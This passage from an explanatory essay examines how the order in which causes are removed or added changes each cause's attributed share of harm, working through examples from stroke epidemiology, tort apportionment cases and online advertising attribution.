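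In models that add effects on the log-odds scale, the sign of the gap can depend on the baseline risk. If two causes each triple the odds and the model has no interaction term, a baseline risk of 1% rises to 2.9% with one cause and 8.3% with both, and the gap is +41 points. A baseline risk of 50% rises to 75% with one cause and 90% with both, and the gap is −11 points. The same odds ratios produce synergy when the harm is rare and redundancy when it is common, because a probability that is already high has little room to rise.

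Data are needed to tell which scale fits real causes, and there are often too few. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a 2017 review, covers seven studies of asbestos and smoking. Among British asbestos workers, the two exposures had a positive additive interaction and no multiplicative one, as expected when relative risks are fixed. For miners and millers in Quebec, the review reports no interaction on either scale. But both interactions can't be absent if smoking and asbestos each cause lung cancer, so the Quebec study was probably too small to detect the one that existed. Its result is not good evidence that each cause's share of those workers' cancers is the same in either order of removal.

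### Three or more causes

With more than two causes, any change of order can be made by swapping adjacent causes, and the formula for two causes describes each swap. If A is removed immediately before B, swapping them leaves every other share unchanged, because each of the other causes is still removed after the same set of causes. A's share falls by the gap, and B's rises by the same amount. The gap is calculated with the earlier causes absent and the later ones present, but the denominator is still the original risk.

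If every such gap is zero or positive, for every pair and whatever else is absent, then moving a cause later while the others stay in the same sequence never raises its share. Its share is therefore highest in first place and lowest in last. If every gap is zero or negative, the reverse is true. Mathematicians call the risk supermodular in the first case and submodular in the second. In both cases, calculating a cause's share in first and last place is enough to bound it over all the orders.

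In the cardiovascular study by Rückinger and colleagues, every pair of risk factors appears to be synergistic. Based on the published odds ratios, even someone with all seven factors has a predicted risk of only about 55%, which is low enough for every pair to have a positive gap. The shares for age and diabetes when removed first and last should therefore be their highest and lowest in any of the 5,040 orders. The range is 41 percentage points for age and 10 for diabetes, so the rule that both causes have the same gap does not extend to three or more causes.

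Places in between are harder to interpret. High total cholesterol was fourth in both of Rückinger and colleagues' orders, but its share was 5.5% in one and 12.7% in the other. In the first order it followed age, sex and high blood pressure. In the second it followed diabetes, smoking and low levels of "good" HDL cholesterol, whose removal had together eliminated far fewer cases. A cause's share also need not fall when it is removed later in one particular order than in another. High blood pressure had a larger share in fifth place (15.3%) than in third (11.9%). Ferguson and O'Connell write that one expects a cause's share to decrease the later it is removed, which is reasonable for an average over many orders when the causes have synergy. For independent hazards, the average share increases with later removal.

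When some pairs of causes have synergy and others redundancy, a cause's share can be highest or lowest when it is removed in the middle of the order. Suppose a gas leak, a spark and an arsonist are all present in a building. The leak and the spark together would destroy it, and so would the arsonist alone.

| Removal order | Leak | Spark | Arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, spark, arsonist | 0% | 0% | 100% |
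| Leak, arsonist, spark | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spark, leak, arsonist | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spark, arsonist, leak | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Arsonist, leak, spark | 0% → 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Arsonist, spark, leak | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The arrow marks the only order in which the leak's share is everything rather than nothing. Repairing the leak first does not save the building, because the arsonist still destroys it. Repairing it last makes no difference, because the leak is harmless once the spark has gone. Repairing the leak saves the building only if the arsonist has gone and the spark remains. Someone who calculated the leak's share only in first and last place would get zero both times and might conclude that the order did not matter. With three causes, being sure of avoiding that mistake requires calculating the share after each of the four possible sets of earlier removals.

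## Estimating the shares when causes affect one another

In most of the examples so far, removing one cause left the others as common as before. A gas leak does not produce sparks, and smoking does not expose anyone to asbestos. But a bad diet can raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure can cause a stroke. Because diet affects blood pressure, diet is upstream of blood pressure, and blood pressure is downstream of diet.

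Ferguson and colleagues point out that removing bad diets first changes blood pressure's share in two ways. It prevents some strokes that treating high blood pressure would otherwise have prevented, and it leaves fewer people with high blood pressure to treat.

A hypothetical population shows the second effect by itself. Suppose that 10,000 people all eat badly and half of them have high blood pressure, but only a fifth would have it if they all ate well. Everyone has a 1% baseline risk of a stroke, a bad diet adds 1 percentage point, and high blood pressure adds 4, which makes 400 strokes in total. Because these risks add up, the order of removal would not matter if diet had no effect on blood pressure.

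If we remove bad diets first, we prevent the 100 strokes that diet causes directly. We also prevent 120 strokes among the 3,000 people who no longer have high blood pressure, so diet's share is 220/400, or 55%. Another 2,000 people still have high blood pressure, and removing it then prevents 80 more strokes, or 20%. If we remove high blood pressure first, its share is 50%, and diet's share is only the 25% that it causes directly.

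| Calculation | Diet | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet removed first | 55% | 20% | 75% |
| Blood pressure removed first | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Single regression, either order | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The 120 strokes required both the bad diet and the high blood pressure it produced, so we attribute them to whichever cause we remove first. The formula for the gap still works as long as each risk in it is calculated after the remaining causes have responded.

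The last row shows the result from a single regression model, even if its risks are exactly right. To remove bad diets, a researcher changes everybody's recorded diet but keeps each person's actual blood pressure, as Rückinger and colleagues did with their seven factors. The resulting shares are right when blood pressure is removed first but wrong by 30 percentage points when diet is removed first. The total is right in either order because neither cause can affect the other once both are removed.

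Leaving blood pressure out of the regression can work for diet alone, because the strokes that diet causes by raising blood pressure then count towards diet. It fails when bad diets and heart conditions are removed together, a case Ferguson and colleagues consider, because high blood pressure contributes to both heart conditions and strokes. Omitting it means that strokes caused by high blood pressure are counted towards heart conditions, while including it means that diet's share excludes the strokes diet causes by raising blood pressure. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes a more general form of this mistake, the "Table 2 fallacy", which is reading every coefficient in one regression as a comparable effect, although no single set of adjustments suits every variable.

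### Simulating what happens downstream

Ferguson and colleagues replace the single regression with a model of how all the causes arise. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. Include any common cause of two variables in the graph.
2. For each variable that has arrows pointing to it, fit a model that predicts it from its direct causes.
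3. Set the first cause to its reference level for everybody, whatever its own causes would have made it.
4. Simulate new values for the variables it directly affects, then for the variables that those affect, and so on until the disease. Leave everything upstream as it was.
5. Calculate the cause's share in the usual way, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next cause, starting from the simulated population with the first cause still absent.

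Suppose that smoking raises blood pressure and we remove high blood pressure first. The simulation changes who has a stroke but not anyone's smoking. When we then remove smoking, blood pressure stays normal, so smoking's share includes only the strokes it causes in other ways. If we remove smoking first, some people's blood pressure becomes normal, and the strokes this prevents count towards smoking's share.

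Simply looking at people who already have normal blood pressure would not show the effect of removing high blood pressure. Fewer of them may smoke, so the calculation would also lower the smoking rate, as if high blood pressure caused people to smoke. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same criticism of a common way to divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs, which can introduce "anti-causal effects".

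The simulation assumes that removing a cause does not change how the other variables respond to their causes. For example, if people who stopped smoking became more sensitive to salt, the fitted models would no longer describe them unless the models included that interaction.

### Ten causes of stroke

Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to INTERSTROKE, a study that compared stroke patients in 32 countries with people of the same age, gender and region who had not had a stroke. Their analysis covered the patients with ischaemic strokes, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain.

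They arranged ten risk factors in stages. Five behaviours, counting stress as one, can affect blood pressure, blood lipids and waist–hip ratio. These eight factors can affect diabetes and heart conditions such as atrial fibrillation, and all ten can affect stroke directly. Because the study contained far more stroke patients than a random sample would, they weighted the data to match a rate of 3.5 first strokes per 1,000 people a year.

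They sampled 10,000 removal orders at random, then repeated the calculation with a graph in which each factor affects only stroke, the implicit assumption in a single regression. The table gives each factor's average share over the sampled orders.

| Risk factor | With downstream effects | Direct effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
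| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Blood lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Waist–hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The joint fraction is 88.6% with either graph. Including downstream effects moves 2.7 percentage points from the five physical conditions to the five behaviours, and inactivity alone gains slightly more than that. This makes sense if exercise lowers blood pressure and reduces fat around the waist, since some strokes that a regression attributes to those conditions would not have happened if people had been active.

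These differences are fairly small, but they are averages, and the shares in particular orders can be further off. Ferguson and colleagues found the largest discrepancy when inactivity was removed first. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* (O'Connell and Ferguson, 2022) gives figures for that case from a separate analysis of INTERSTROKE. Inactivity's share was 40%, but only 34% without its effects on blood pressure, lipids and waist–hip ratio. This 6-point difference is twice the difference between the averages, although the two analyses used slightly different variables.

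An average is less distorted partly because it includes orders in which the regression makes little or no error. Once blood pressure, lipids and the other downstream conditions are removed, inactivity can no longer act through them, so ignoring those pathways causes no error. In the invented population, the regression's share for diet was off by 30 points in one order and correct in the other, so its average was off by 15. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. High blood pressure is downstream of the behaviours but upstream of diabetes and heart conditions. A regression gives it too small a share when it is removed first, because the regression misses the diabetes and heart disease that its removal would prevent. The share is too large when high blood pressure is removed after the behaviours, because the regression ignores that it should already have become rarer.

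O'Connell and Ferguson's results also show that the order of removal can matter for the different effects of a single cause. Stopping inactivity from affecting blood pressure would prevent an estimated 4.2% of strokes if inactivity's other effects on stroke risk remained, but only 2.5% if they had already been removed.

### Why alcohol moves the other way

Counting downstream effects lowered alcohol's average share from 1.7% to 1.4%, although one would expect it to raise the share of an upstream cause. In the fitted models, binge drinking directly raises the risk of stroke by 83% and the odds of high blood pressure by 65%, compared with not drinking. But it lowers the odds of being in the worst third for blood lipids by 44% and the odds of a heart condition by 11.5%. Removing alcohol in the simulation therefore worsens some people's lipids, and the resulting strokes offset part of the benefit.

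The evidence for this is stronger in particular orders than in the average. Each average has a simulation error of about 0.16 percentage points, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Alcohol's share was more clearly lower when downstream effects were included and alcohol was among the first three causes removed, while most of the conditions it affects were still present.

Smoking's average share fell by more, from 7.1% to 6.4%. Smoking's downstream effects may also have been protective on balance, or removing inactivity may have prevented more strokes, leaving fewer to attribute to smoking.

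This does not show that drinking protects the heart. Ferguson and colleagues note that people may have changed their drinking after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, which would be reverse causation. They describe their graph and models as "surely at best rough approximations to the truth".

### Smoking, blood pressure and diabetes

Ferguson and O'Connell have published software, graphPAF, that carries out these steps. They used it on the simulated stroke data in which removing both smoking and high blood pressure prevents 37.5% of strokes and removing diabetes last prevents a further 2.3%. The diabetes figure varies between 2.3% and 2.4% when the simulation is repeated. The limited number of people in the data adds much more uncertainty, giving a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.9%.

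Ferguson and O'Connell, in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions*, also calculated each cause's average share in each place:

| Cause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 9.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| High blood pressure | 27.5% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| Diabetes | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Diabetes's share falls by more than half when it is removed last instead of first. Ferguson and O'Connell explain this by placing diabetes upstream of smoking and high blood pressure, but their own graph places it downstream of both, and their code lists both as direct causes of diabetes. A cause's share can fall when it is removed later, whether it is upstream or downstream, so the figures alone cannot be used to tell which description is right. But the calculation follows the graph, which is also more plausible because diabetes does not make people take up smoking.

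A rough calculation suggests how much of the loss comes from diabetes becoming rarer. Removing smoking and high blood pressure first prevents about 38% of strokes. If removing diabetes then prevented the same 5.4% of the remaining strokes, its share would be 3.4% of the original total. The estimated share is about one percentage point lower than that. Some of this difference is probably due to diabetes having become rarer, but some may arise because people with diabetes often also have high blood pressure, so removing high blood pressure had already prevented a larger proportion of their strokes than of other people's.

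When smoking is removed first, its share is 9.9% here, compared with 11.3% in the earlier calculation, which used a smaller graph without lipids, waist–hip ratio or diabetes. Adding intermediate steps to a correct graph should not change the total effect of removing smoking, so the difference must come from the fitted models and the randomness of the simulation. It is larger than any change from moving smoking to another place in the order, so in these data the choice of model affects smoking's share more than the order does.

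### When the graph or the data are wrong

Confounding can distort the estimate for any arrow in the graph, including arrows between two risk factors. If poverty raised both stress and blood pressure, and the models left it out, they would overestimate how much removing stress would lower blood pressure.

Omitting an arrow from the causal graph also attributes some of the risk to the wrong cause. In the code for the stroke example, waist–hip ratio does not affect blood pressure, although obesity is a well-known cause of hypertension. Strokes that obesity causes by raising blood pressure are therefore attributed to blood pressure, even when obesity is removed first. Using a single regression leads to the same error, but here it affects only one pair of causes.

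In *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors in children*, Ko, Williams and colleagues (2022) applied the method to anaemia surveys using several biologically plausible graphs, and found a negligible share for iron deficiency each time. Their other methods had given between 2% and 36% for children, depending on the country, and between 3% and 46% for women. Since iron deficiency certainly causes anaemia, the negligible estimates are hard to believe. Ko and colleagues suspect they got these results because their risk-factor categories were too crude, they could not measure some confounders, and surveys taken at a single time could not show which conditions came first.

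INTERSTROKE has a similar problem with timing, because its researchers did not ask about people's habits until after the stroke. Following people over many years and measuring them repeatedly helps researchers distinguish a change in drinking before a diagnosis from one after it, although an illness that began before the study could still have changed people's habits. *Hypothetical blood-pressure-lowering interventions and risk of stroke and dementia* uses a closely related method that predicts each measurement from earlier ones and simulates the life histories of 10,000 people under a chosen blood pressure target.

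Even with better data, Levine's objection that the effect of removing a cause depends on how it is removed would still stand. In the INTERSTROKE analysis, removing bad diets means giving everybody a diet score in the best third, which many different diets would achieve. One with less salt might lower blood pressure a great deal, leaving less for blood pressure to account for later, while another with the same score might mainly improve lipids and leave less for them. An unclear definition of one cause therefore makes the shares of later causes unclear too.

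Epidemiologists disagree about how precisely a causal claim must specify an intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if causal claims require a well-specified intervention, conditions such as obesity and hypertension no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists can study only interventions. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* rejects that conclusion but defends the demand for precision, because "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous. Losing fat from the waist probably affects the heart differently from losing it from the hips. For attributable fractions, the case for precision seems stronger. Obesity can be a cause of stroke even if there is no single number of strokes that its absence would prevent, but a sequential fraction requires such a number at every step.

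Some downstream causes are easier to define in this way than others. O'Connell and Ferguson suggest that a pill might reproduce exercise's effect on blood pressure without affecting strokes in any other way, but they know of no obvious way to do the same for waist–hip ratio.

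## Removing upstream causes first

In the invented population where bad diets raised blood pressure, 120 strokes required both the bad diet and the high blood pressure it produced. Many people would attribute those strokes to the diet, since the stroke patients had high blood pressure only because of what they ate. That suggests always removing an upstream cause before the causes it affects. Each cause's share then includes the harm it does through later causes as well as the harm it does directly.

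The rule makes the greatest difference in a pure chain, where A causes B, B causes the harm, and neither B nor the harm has any other cause. The rule removes A first because it is upstream. This prevents B and therefore all the harm, so A's share is 100% and B's is 0%. Removing B first would also prevent all the harm, even with A still present, so the shares would be reversed.

The risks alone can't justify this choice. The harm occurs if we leave both causes in place, and never occurs if we remove A, B or both. The same was true of the gas leak and the spark, though neither caused the other. So anyone who attributes all the harm in the chain to A, but would not attribute all of an explosion to the leak, must think it matters that A caused B.

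### Smoking, low birth weight and disability

Mason and Tu turned this idea into a procedure. In their main example, mothers who smoke during pregnancy are more likely to have babies of low birth weight, and these babies are more likely to have a mild intellectual disability. They argue that part of the effect of low birth weight is therefore an effect of smoking and "should be attributed to smoking, not to low birth weight".

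Their first hypothetical population has 2,750 children and 50 cases of disability:

| | Children | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and low birth weight | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Smoking only | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| Low birth weight only | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Neither | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary attributable fraction for smoking. Children of non-smokers have a risk of 1.33%. If all 2,750 children had that risk, there would be 36.7 cases instead of 50, so smoking's share is 26.67%.
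2. Measure the link between the two causes. Low birth weight affects 40% of smokers' children and 33.3% of the others, a ratio of 1.2.
3. Cut the link. Divide the 500 smokers' children with low birth weight by 1.2, which leaves 416.7, and move the other 83.3 to the group with smoking only. Each group keeps its own risk, so the number of cases falls to 49.2.
4. Calculate how many cases low birth weight accounts for in this adjusted population, and divide by the original 50. If every child had the same risk as those of normal weight, there would be 40 cases. The difference of 9.2 gives low birth weight a share of 18.33%.

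The two shares add up to 45%, which is the joint fraction. They are also the sequential fractions we get by removing smoking first. If we remove low birth weight first, its share is 20% and smoking's is 25%. Changing the order moves 1.67 percentage points from one cause to the other, or less than one case, because smoking makes low birth weight only slightly more common in this population.

In another of Mason and Tu's populations, the two causes also interact. The upstream cause gets 14.29% and the downstream cause 29.12%, which leaves 6.59 percentage points of a joint fraction of 50%. Mason and Tu report this remainder as a separate item, the interaction. (Smoking and low birth weight no longer fit these numbers, because the upstream cause now goes with less of the downstream one.)

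The separate item is easy to misread. It equals the joint fraction minus the other two figures, so it is positive when the causes are redundant and negative when they have synergy. In this example, the children with both risk factors had 15 cases, compared with the 18.3 predicted by adding the separate effects. For the workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the same procedure would give 85.1% for smoking, 78.9% for asbestos and −66.7% for the interaction.

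Mason and Tu's procedure differs slightly from removing upstream causes first, because it assigns only the harm that passes along the link between the causes. An ordinary sequential fraction would also give the downstream cause in the last example the interaction, raising its share from 29.12% to 35.71%. Leaving the interaction unassigned seems right to the extent that the case for causal order depends on one cause having produced the other, since that reasoning doesn't apply to harm that needs two causes when neither produced the other. But anyone who wants to divide a single total among the causes is left with an interaction that belongs to none of them in particular.

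Mason and Tu's most persuasive example is a paradox described by Wilcox. Babies born at high altitude are lighter on average, and lighter babies are more likely to die, but altitude need not raise mortality. Mason and Tu created artificial data in which each baby's risk depends on how far its weight is from the average at its altitude. In these data, a standard adjustment for birth weight makes high altitude look protective, with an odds ratio of 0.86, while Mason and Tu's procedure correctly gives altitude a share of 0%.

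This is a good reason to let birth weight respond when we remove high altitude, but a weaker reason to remove altitude first. The stroke simulation by Ferguson and colleagues also let downstream causes respond, in every removal order.

### Adding causes to a safe world

We could also start with a world that has none of the causes and add them one at a time, crediting each with the rise in risk it produces. This gives the same shares as removing them from the actual world in the reverse order.

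To see why, suppose we remove three causes in the order A, B, C. We pass through four worlds: the actual one, one without A, one without A and B, and one without any of the three. If we then add the causes back in the order C, B, A, we pass through the same worlds in reverse. Removing B takes us from the world without A to the world without A and B, and adding B takes us back. The risk changes by the same amount, and we divide that change by the same original risk, so B's share is the same. The argument works for any number of causes, because the causes that come before a given cause in the removal order come after it in the order of addition, so they are absent at its turn in both.

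This assumes that every absent cause stays at its reference level, as in Ferguson and colleagues' definition, so that the same set of absent causes always gives the same world.

Taking the upstream cause first therefore gives opposite results depending on whether we remove causes or add them. In the chain, adding A first does nothing, because B is still absent. Adding B then produces all the harm, so B, the downstream cause, gets 100% of the share.

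The same reversal can occur when one cause amplifies another without producing it. Suppose campfires give a village a 10% chance of burning down, or 40% in a drought. A drought doesn't start fires, so the village is safe without campfires. The drought is upstream because it affects how fiercely the fires burn.

| Procedure | Drought | Campfires |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the drought, then the campfires | 75% | 25% |
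| Remove the campfires, then the drought | 0% | 100% |
| Add the drought, then the campfires | 0% | 100% |
| Add the campfires, then the drought | 75% | 25% |

An amplifier that multiplies a risk by m gets a share of 1 − 1/m if we remove it first, and nothing if we add it first. If racing is an upstream amplifier of misalignment and misuse, its share will likewise depend on whether we remove it first or add it first.

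Some researchers do add causes starting from the upstream end. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, considers giving a model its inputs one at a time, with causal ancestors before their descendants. An ancestor gets credit for its effect on the prediction while its descendants are still unspecified, and the descendants get credit for whatever they add. In a pure chain this would favour A, because B starts out unspecified rather than absent, so once we know that A is present, we expect B and the harm to follow.

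We could adopt a similar rule for risks by letting each added cause bring its effects with it. Adding A to a safe world would then add B too, so A would get 100% whether we removed it first or added it first. This matches the intuition about chains, but it drops the condition that made adding a cause the reverse of removing it. The rule also makes no difference to the drought, which doesn't cause campfires and so still gets nothing when we add it to a world without them.

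Removal starts from the actual world, but this is a weak reason to prefer it to adding causes. Only the first removal compares the actual world with an imaginary one, and any cause could go first. Every later step compares two imaginary worlds, as most steps do when we add causes. A better reason would have to come from the purpose of the calculation. The purposes of lawyers and advertisers sometimes favour chronological order, which in both fields usually means *adding* the earliest cause first.

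### Successive wrongdoers

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) analyses cases in which one person injures a victim and another then makes the injury worse. One example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from polio in early childhood, fell on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. A hospital later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee, and she agreed. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and tried to recover some of the money from the hospital trust.

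The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. Without the fall, the hospital would have had no injury to treat, so the trust's negligence would have done no damage.

| Division | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bank's negligence first | £165,953 | £0 |
| Add the bank's negligence first | £53,945 | £112,008 |
| The court's decision | £81,947 | £84,006 |

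Adding the wrongs in the order they happened makes each wrongdoer pay for the damage that followed his own act. Ferey and Dehez say this solution seems natural at first sight but may be unfair, since there would have been no amputation without the fall. If the first wrong is removed first instead, the hospital pays nothing.

They propose that nobody should pay less than the damage he would have caused alone, or more than the additional damage his involvement caused. In this case, those limits are the amounts each party would pay under the two removal orders. The court chose a point between them, holding the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. This is the same as giving a weight of 25% to the order that removes the bank's negligence first and 75% to the reverse. The court based this split on who it thought was more at fault, not on the causal graph or the order of events.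 *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) likewise treats causation and degree of misconduct as separate bases for dividing damage.

Some American courts have come closer to assigning harm strictly in the order its causes occurred. In *Dillon*, a boy falling from a bridge towards the rocks grabbed an electric wire that the power company had negligently left exposed, and was killed. The court limited what the company owed to the value of his prospects at that moment, when he was probably about to be badly hurt or killed anyway. This seems reasonable, since the company's negligence could deprive him only of the prospects he still had once he was falling.

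Dividing damage by chronology is harder to defend when the first wrongdoer's act created the opportunity for the second. In another case, a crew negligently let their ship catch fire at a dock, and the dock's owner negligently sent it away before the fire was out. The court charged the dock owner with all of the further damage. The notes to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, criticise this division because the crew's negligence had also caused the further damage, which would not have happened without the original fire.

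Deterrence may require giving up on shares altogether. Ferey and Dehez report that, under certain circumstances, the best incentives would make the first wrongdoer pay for all the damage and the second also pay for all the aggravation. In Mrs Webb's case, the bank would owe £165,953 and the trust £112,008, or £277,961 together. Each party's amount is how much the damage would fall if its wrong alone were absent, so no removal order is needed. Each would then pay for all the harm it could have prevented, but together they would pay far more than the damage.

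Payments that must add up to the damage can still encourage some care. Huettner and Karos (2023), in *Liability Situations with Successive Tortfeasors*, derive a unique division for causal chains of wrongs from familiar principles of tort law, and show that it gives people an incentive to take a certain level of care. The division depends on those principles, because a causal chain alone does not determine who should pay for what.

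Ferey and Dehez regard two successive wrongdoers as causally equal if the first caused no immediate damage. A court that considered only causation and treated equals equally would therefore split the harm in a pure chain 50–50 between A and B, although A came first and B would not have happened without it.

### The last click

Online advertisers face a similar problem when someone sees several advertisements before buying. Luo and colleagues describe a common practice called last-click attribution, which gives all the credit to the last advertisement a customer clicked. They object that this rule ignores how earlier display advertisements can make people more likely to respond to a later search advertisement.

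*A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (Shender, Nasiri Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes a more careful method that also favours later advertisements. It estimates how often a customer would buy with all the advertisements, then removes them one at a time, starting with the most recent, and recalculates after each removal. This is the same as adding them in the order the customer saw them, so each gets credit for what it added to the earlier ones.

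In one example, a customer's purchase rate is 1 without advertising. The first advertisement alone doubles it, the second alone triples it, and the two together raise it to 6, so there are 5 units of credit to divide between them.

| Rule | First advertisement | Second advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the second advertisement first | 1 | 4 |
| Remove the first advertisement first | 3 | 2 |
| Last click, if the customer clicked the second | 0 | 5 |

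Removing the second advertisement first gives it four times as much credit as the first, while the reverse order gives the first advertisement more. The last-click rule matches neither order, because it also takes away the unit of credit the first advertisement would have earned by itself.

Shender and colleagues admit that giving the later advertisement all the credit for the synergy may seem unfair, but they designed the method to help advertisers decide how much to bid for each slot. An advertiser bidding on the first slot does not know whether there will be a second, so it can reasonably ignore the extra purchases the two might produce together. When it bids on the second slot, the customer has already been shown the first advertisement, and the extra purchases depend on whether the advertiser wins this slot. For comparing past campaigns, they suggest that splitting the synergy evenly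 may be better, which would give the two advertisements 2 and 3.

The best argument for adding causes chronologically is probably that people who act later can take the earlier causes as given, while people who act earlier often can't know what will follow. The argument is weak when the people who act earlier can know. For example, someone who sells cigarettes to a pregnant woman has good reason to expect that smoking may lower her baby's birth weight, so there is no reason to ignore the consequences of the low weight when assessing the sale just because it comes later.

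Removing upstream causes first is also useful, for example when a health ministry is confident of preventing smoking in pregnancy and wants to know how many disabilities low birth weight would still cause. In Mason and Tu's first population, it would still cause 18.33% of the original cases. If smoking is going to continue, however, the useful figure for a programme against low birth weight is 20%, even though the causal link from smoking to birth weight is the same in both situations.

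### Branches, loops and earlier causes

Even if we remove upstream causes first, the causal graph may allow many orders. In the stroke study by Ferguson and colleagues, the rule fixes the order of the three stages but not the order within them. The stages contain five, three and two causes, so 5! × 3! × 2!, or 1,440, of the 3,628,800 possible orders remain. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether to remove smoking before inactivity. The rule does not narrow the choice for smoking and asbestos, because neither exposure affects the other. Both orders are acceptable, so each exposure's share can still change by 66.7 percentage points.

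Even a partial graph can be useful. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that someone who knows of only one causal ancestor can put it first and average over the orders of everything else. For a known graph that allows many orders, *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) gives a way to sample them with equal probability. The graph does not determine whether to average over those orders.

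Another option is to treat causes that are on an equal footing as a single block. *shapr* (2025) describes software for explaining predictions that lets users group variables in this way and draw causal arrows only between the groups. In the stroke study, we would remove all five behaviours together, and their combined share would be the same whatever order we chose within the block. But this would not tell us how much of the risk to attribute to smoking in particular.

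Feedback loops pose a different problem because no cause in a loop comes first. People who exercise little tend to gain weight, and the extra weight can make exercise harder. Ferguson and colleagues exclude such loops by assuming that earlier stages affect later ones and never the reverse, which they describe as a simplification.

One reply is to divide each cause by date. Inactivity at age 40 can affect weight at 41, which can affect inactivity at 42, so the loop becomes a chain whose parts we can remove in order. This works well if researchers measured both inactivity and weight repeatedly, but those in the stroke study did not. It also means removing inactivity at one age at a time instead of across all ages. Inactivity across all ages is both upstream and downstream of weight, so to keep each cause whole, we would have to put the two in one block and give up on separate shares.

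Every upstream cause has causes of its own. In the invented population, removing bad diets first gave diet a share of 55% and high blood pressure 20%. Suppose these people ate badly only because no shop nearby sold fresh food. If we add the lack of shops to the list and remove it first, everybody eats well, so the lack of shops gets the 55% and diet gets nothing. If a planning decision kept the shops away, removing that decision first would give it the 55% instead. High blood pressure still gets 20% each time, provided that the earlier causes act only through diet.

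The usual reply is that the list of causes has to start somewhere, and that where it starts depends on the purpose of the calculation. Ferguson and colleagues place education and region upstream of people's habits in their graph, but adjust for these factors instead of giving them shares. The court in Mrs Webb's case assigned none of the damages to her childhood polio, although it came before the fall and had left her leg vulnerable. Both decisions are sensible, because a share for region is of little use in a study of changeable risk factors, and nobody could recover money from a virus. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the upstream cause gets the credit partly because someone chose to begin the list there.

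Removing downstream causes first has the same problem. Every ischaemic stroke involves a blocked vessel, so if we added blocked vessels to the list of causes and removed them first, they would be assigned 100% of the risk, leaving none for the ten risk factors in the stroke study.

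## Removing the largest or the most tractable cause first

Someone planning a prevention programme may care more about which cause to tackle first than about which came first. Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential fractions with planners in mind, and the title of their 1995 paper describes the fractions as "aids in the selection of preventive strategies". According to Mason and Tu, Eide and Gefeller thought the best strategy was to start with the cause that has the largest attributable fraction by itself, and did not suggest ordering causes by which affects which.

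In the chronic cough example, smoking therefore goes first and gets 41.2%, which leaves 10.0% for dust at work.

Dust might well get a larger share if it were removed first, but the two figures don't determine its own fraction. If exposures to smoke and dust are independent, and each multiplies the risk of a cough by a fixed amount, dust's own fraction is 17.0% and smoking's share when removed second is 34.2%. In that case, removing smoking first makes it look four times as important as dust, although smoking's own fraction is less than two and a half times dust's.

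### Three rules that are easy to confuse

Eide and Gefeller's suggestion, as Mason and Tu report it, settles only the first removal. A planner could continue in at least two ways, and might also ignore size altogether:

- **Largest single fraction first.** Calculate each cause's own fraction with all the others present, and remove the causes in descending order.
- **Largest remaining drop.** After each removal, recalculate what removing each remaining cause would prevent, and take the largest.
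- **Most tractable first.** Remove whichever cause is cheapest or easiest to remove, whatever its size.

Size here means the attributable fraction, which can rank causes very differently from the relative risk. Of the ten stroke risk factors that Ferguson and O'Connell plot, heart conditions have the highest relative risk but rank seventh by approximate attributable fraction, because fewer than 5% of people have them.

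Suppose a factory has 100 accidents a year. Forty require both a wet floor and worn shoes, 10 require only a wet floor, 5 require only worn shoes, 30 come from faulty machines, and 15 would happen anyway. On its own, drying the floors would prevent 50 accidents, replacing the shoes 45, and repairing the machines 30. Replacing the shoes costs the least, and drying the floors costs the most because it requires new drainage.

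| Rule | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single fraction first | Floors, 50% | Shoes, 5% | Machines, 30% |
| Largest remaining drop | Floors, 50% | Machines, 30% | Shoes, 5% |
| Most tractable first | Shoes, 45% | Machines, 30% | Floors, 10% |

All three programmes prevent 85 accidents if the factory completes them. If it stops after two steps, it prevents 55 by following the ranking of single fractions, 80 by choosing the largest remaining drop at each step, and 75 by starting with the cheapest measure. The single-fraction ranking does worst because dry floors have already prevented most of the accidents that new shoes would have prevented.

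### Forecasting the next step

The best argument for any of these orders is that a programme will follow it, because its sequential fractions can then be used to predict how much more disease each step will prevent. Ferguson and O'Connell give the example of a ministry that has successfully tackled smoking and wants to know what to target next. In their simulated stroke data, removing high blood pressure after smoking prevents about another 26% of strokes, while diabetes accounts for only 3.9% on average over all the removal orders, so blood pressure is the better target. Benichou similarly writes that the meaningful orders depend on what a prevention programme could do in practice in a given population.

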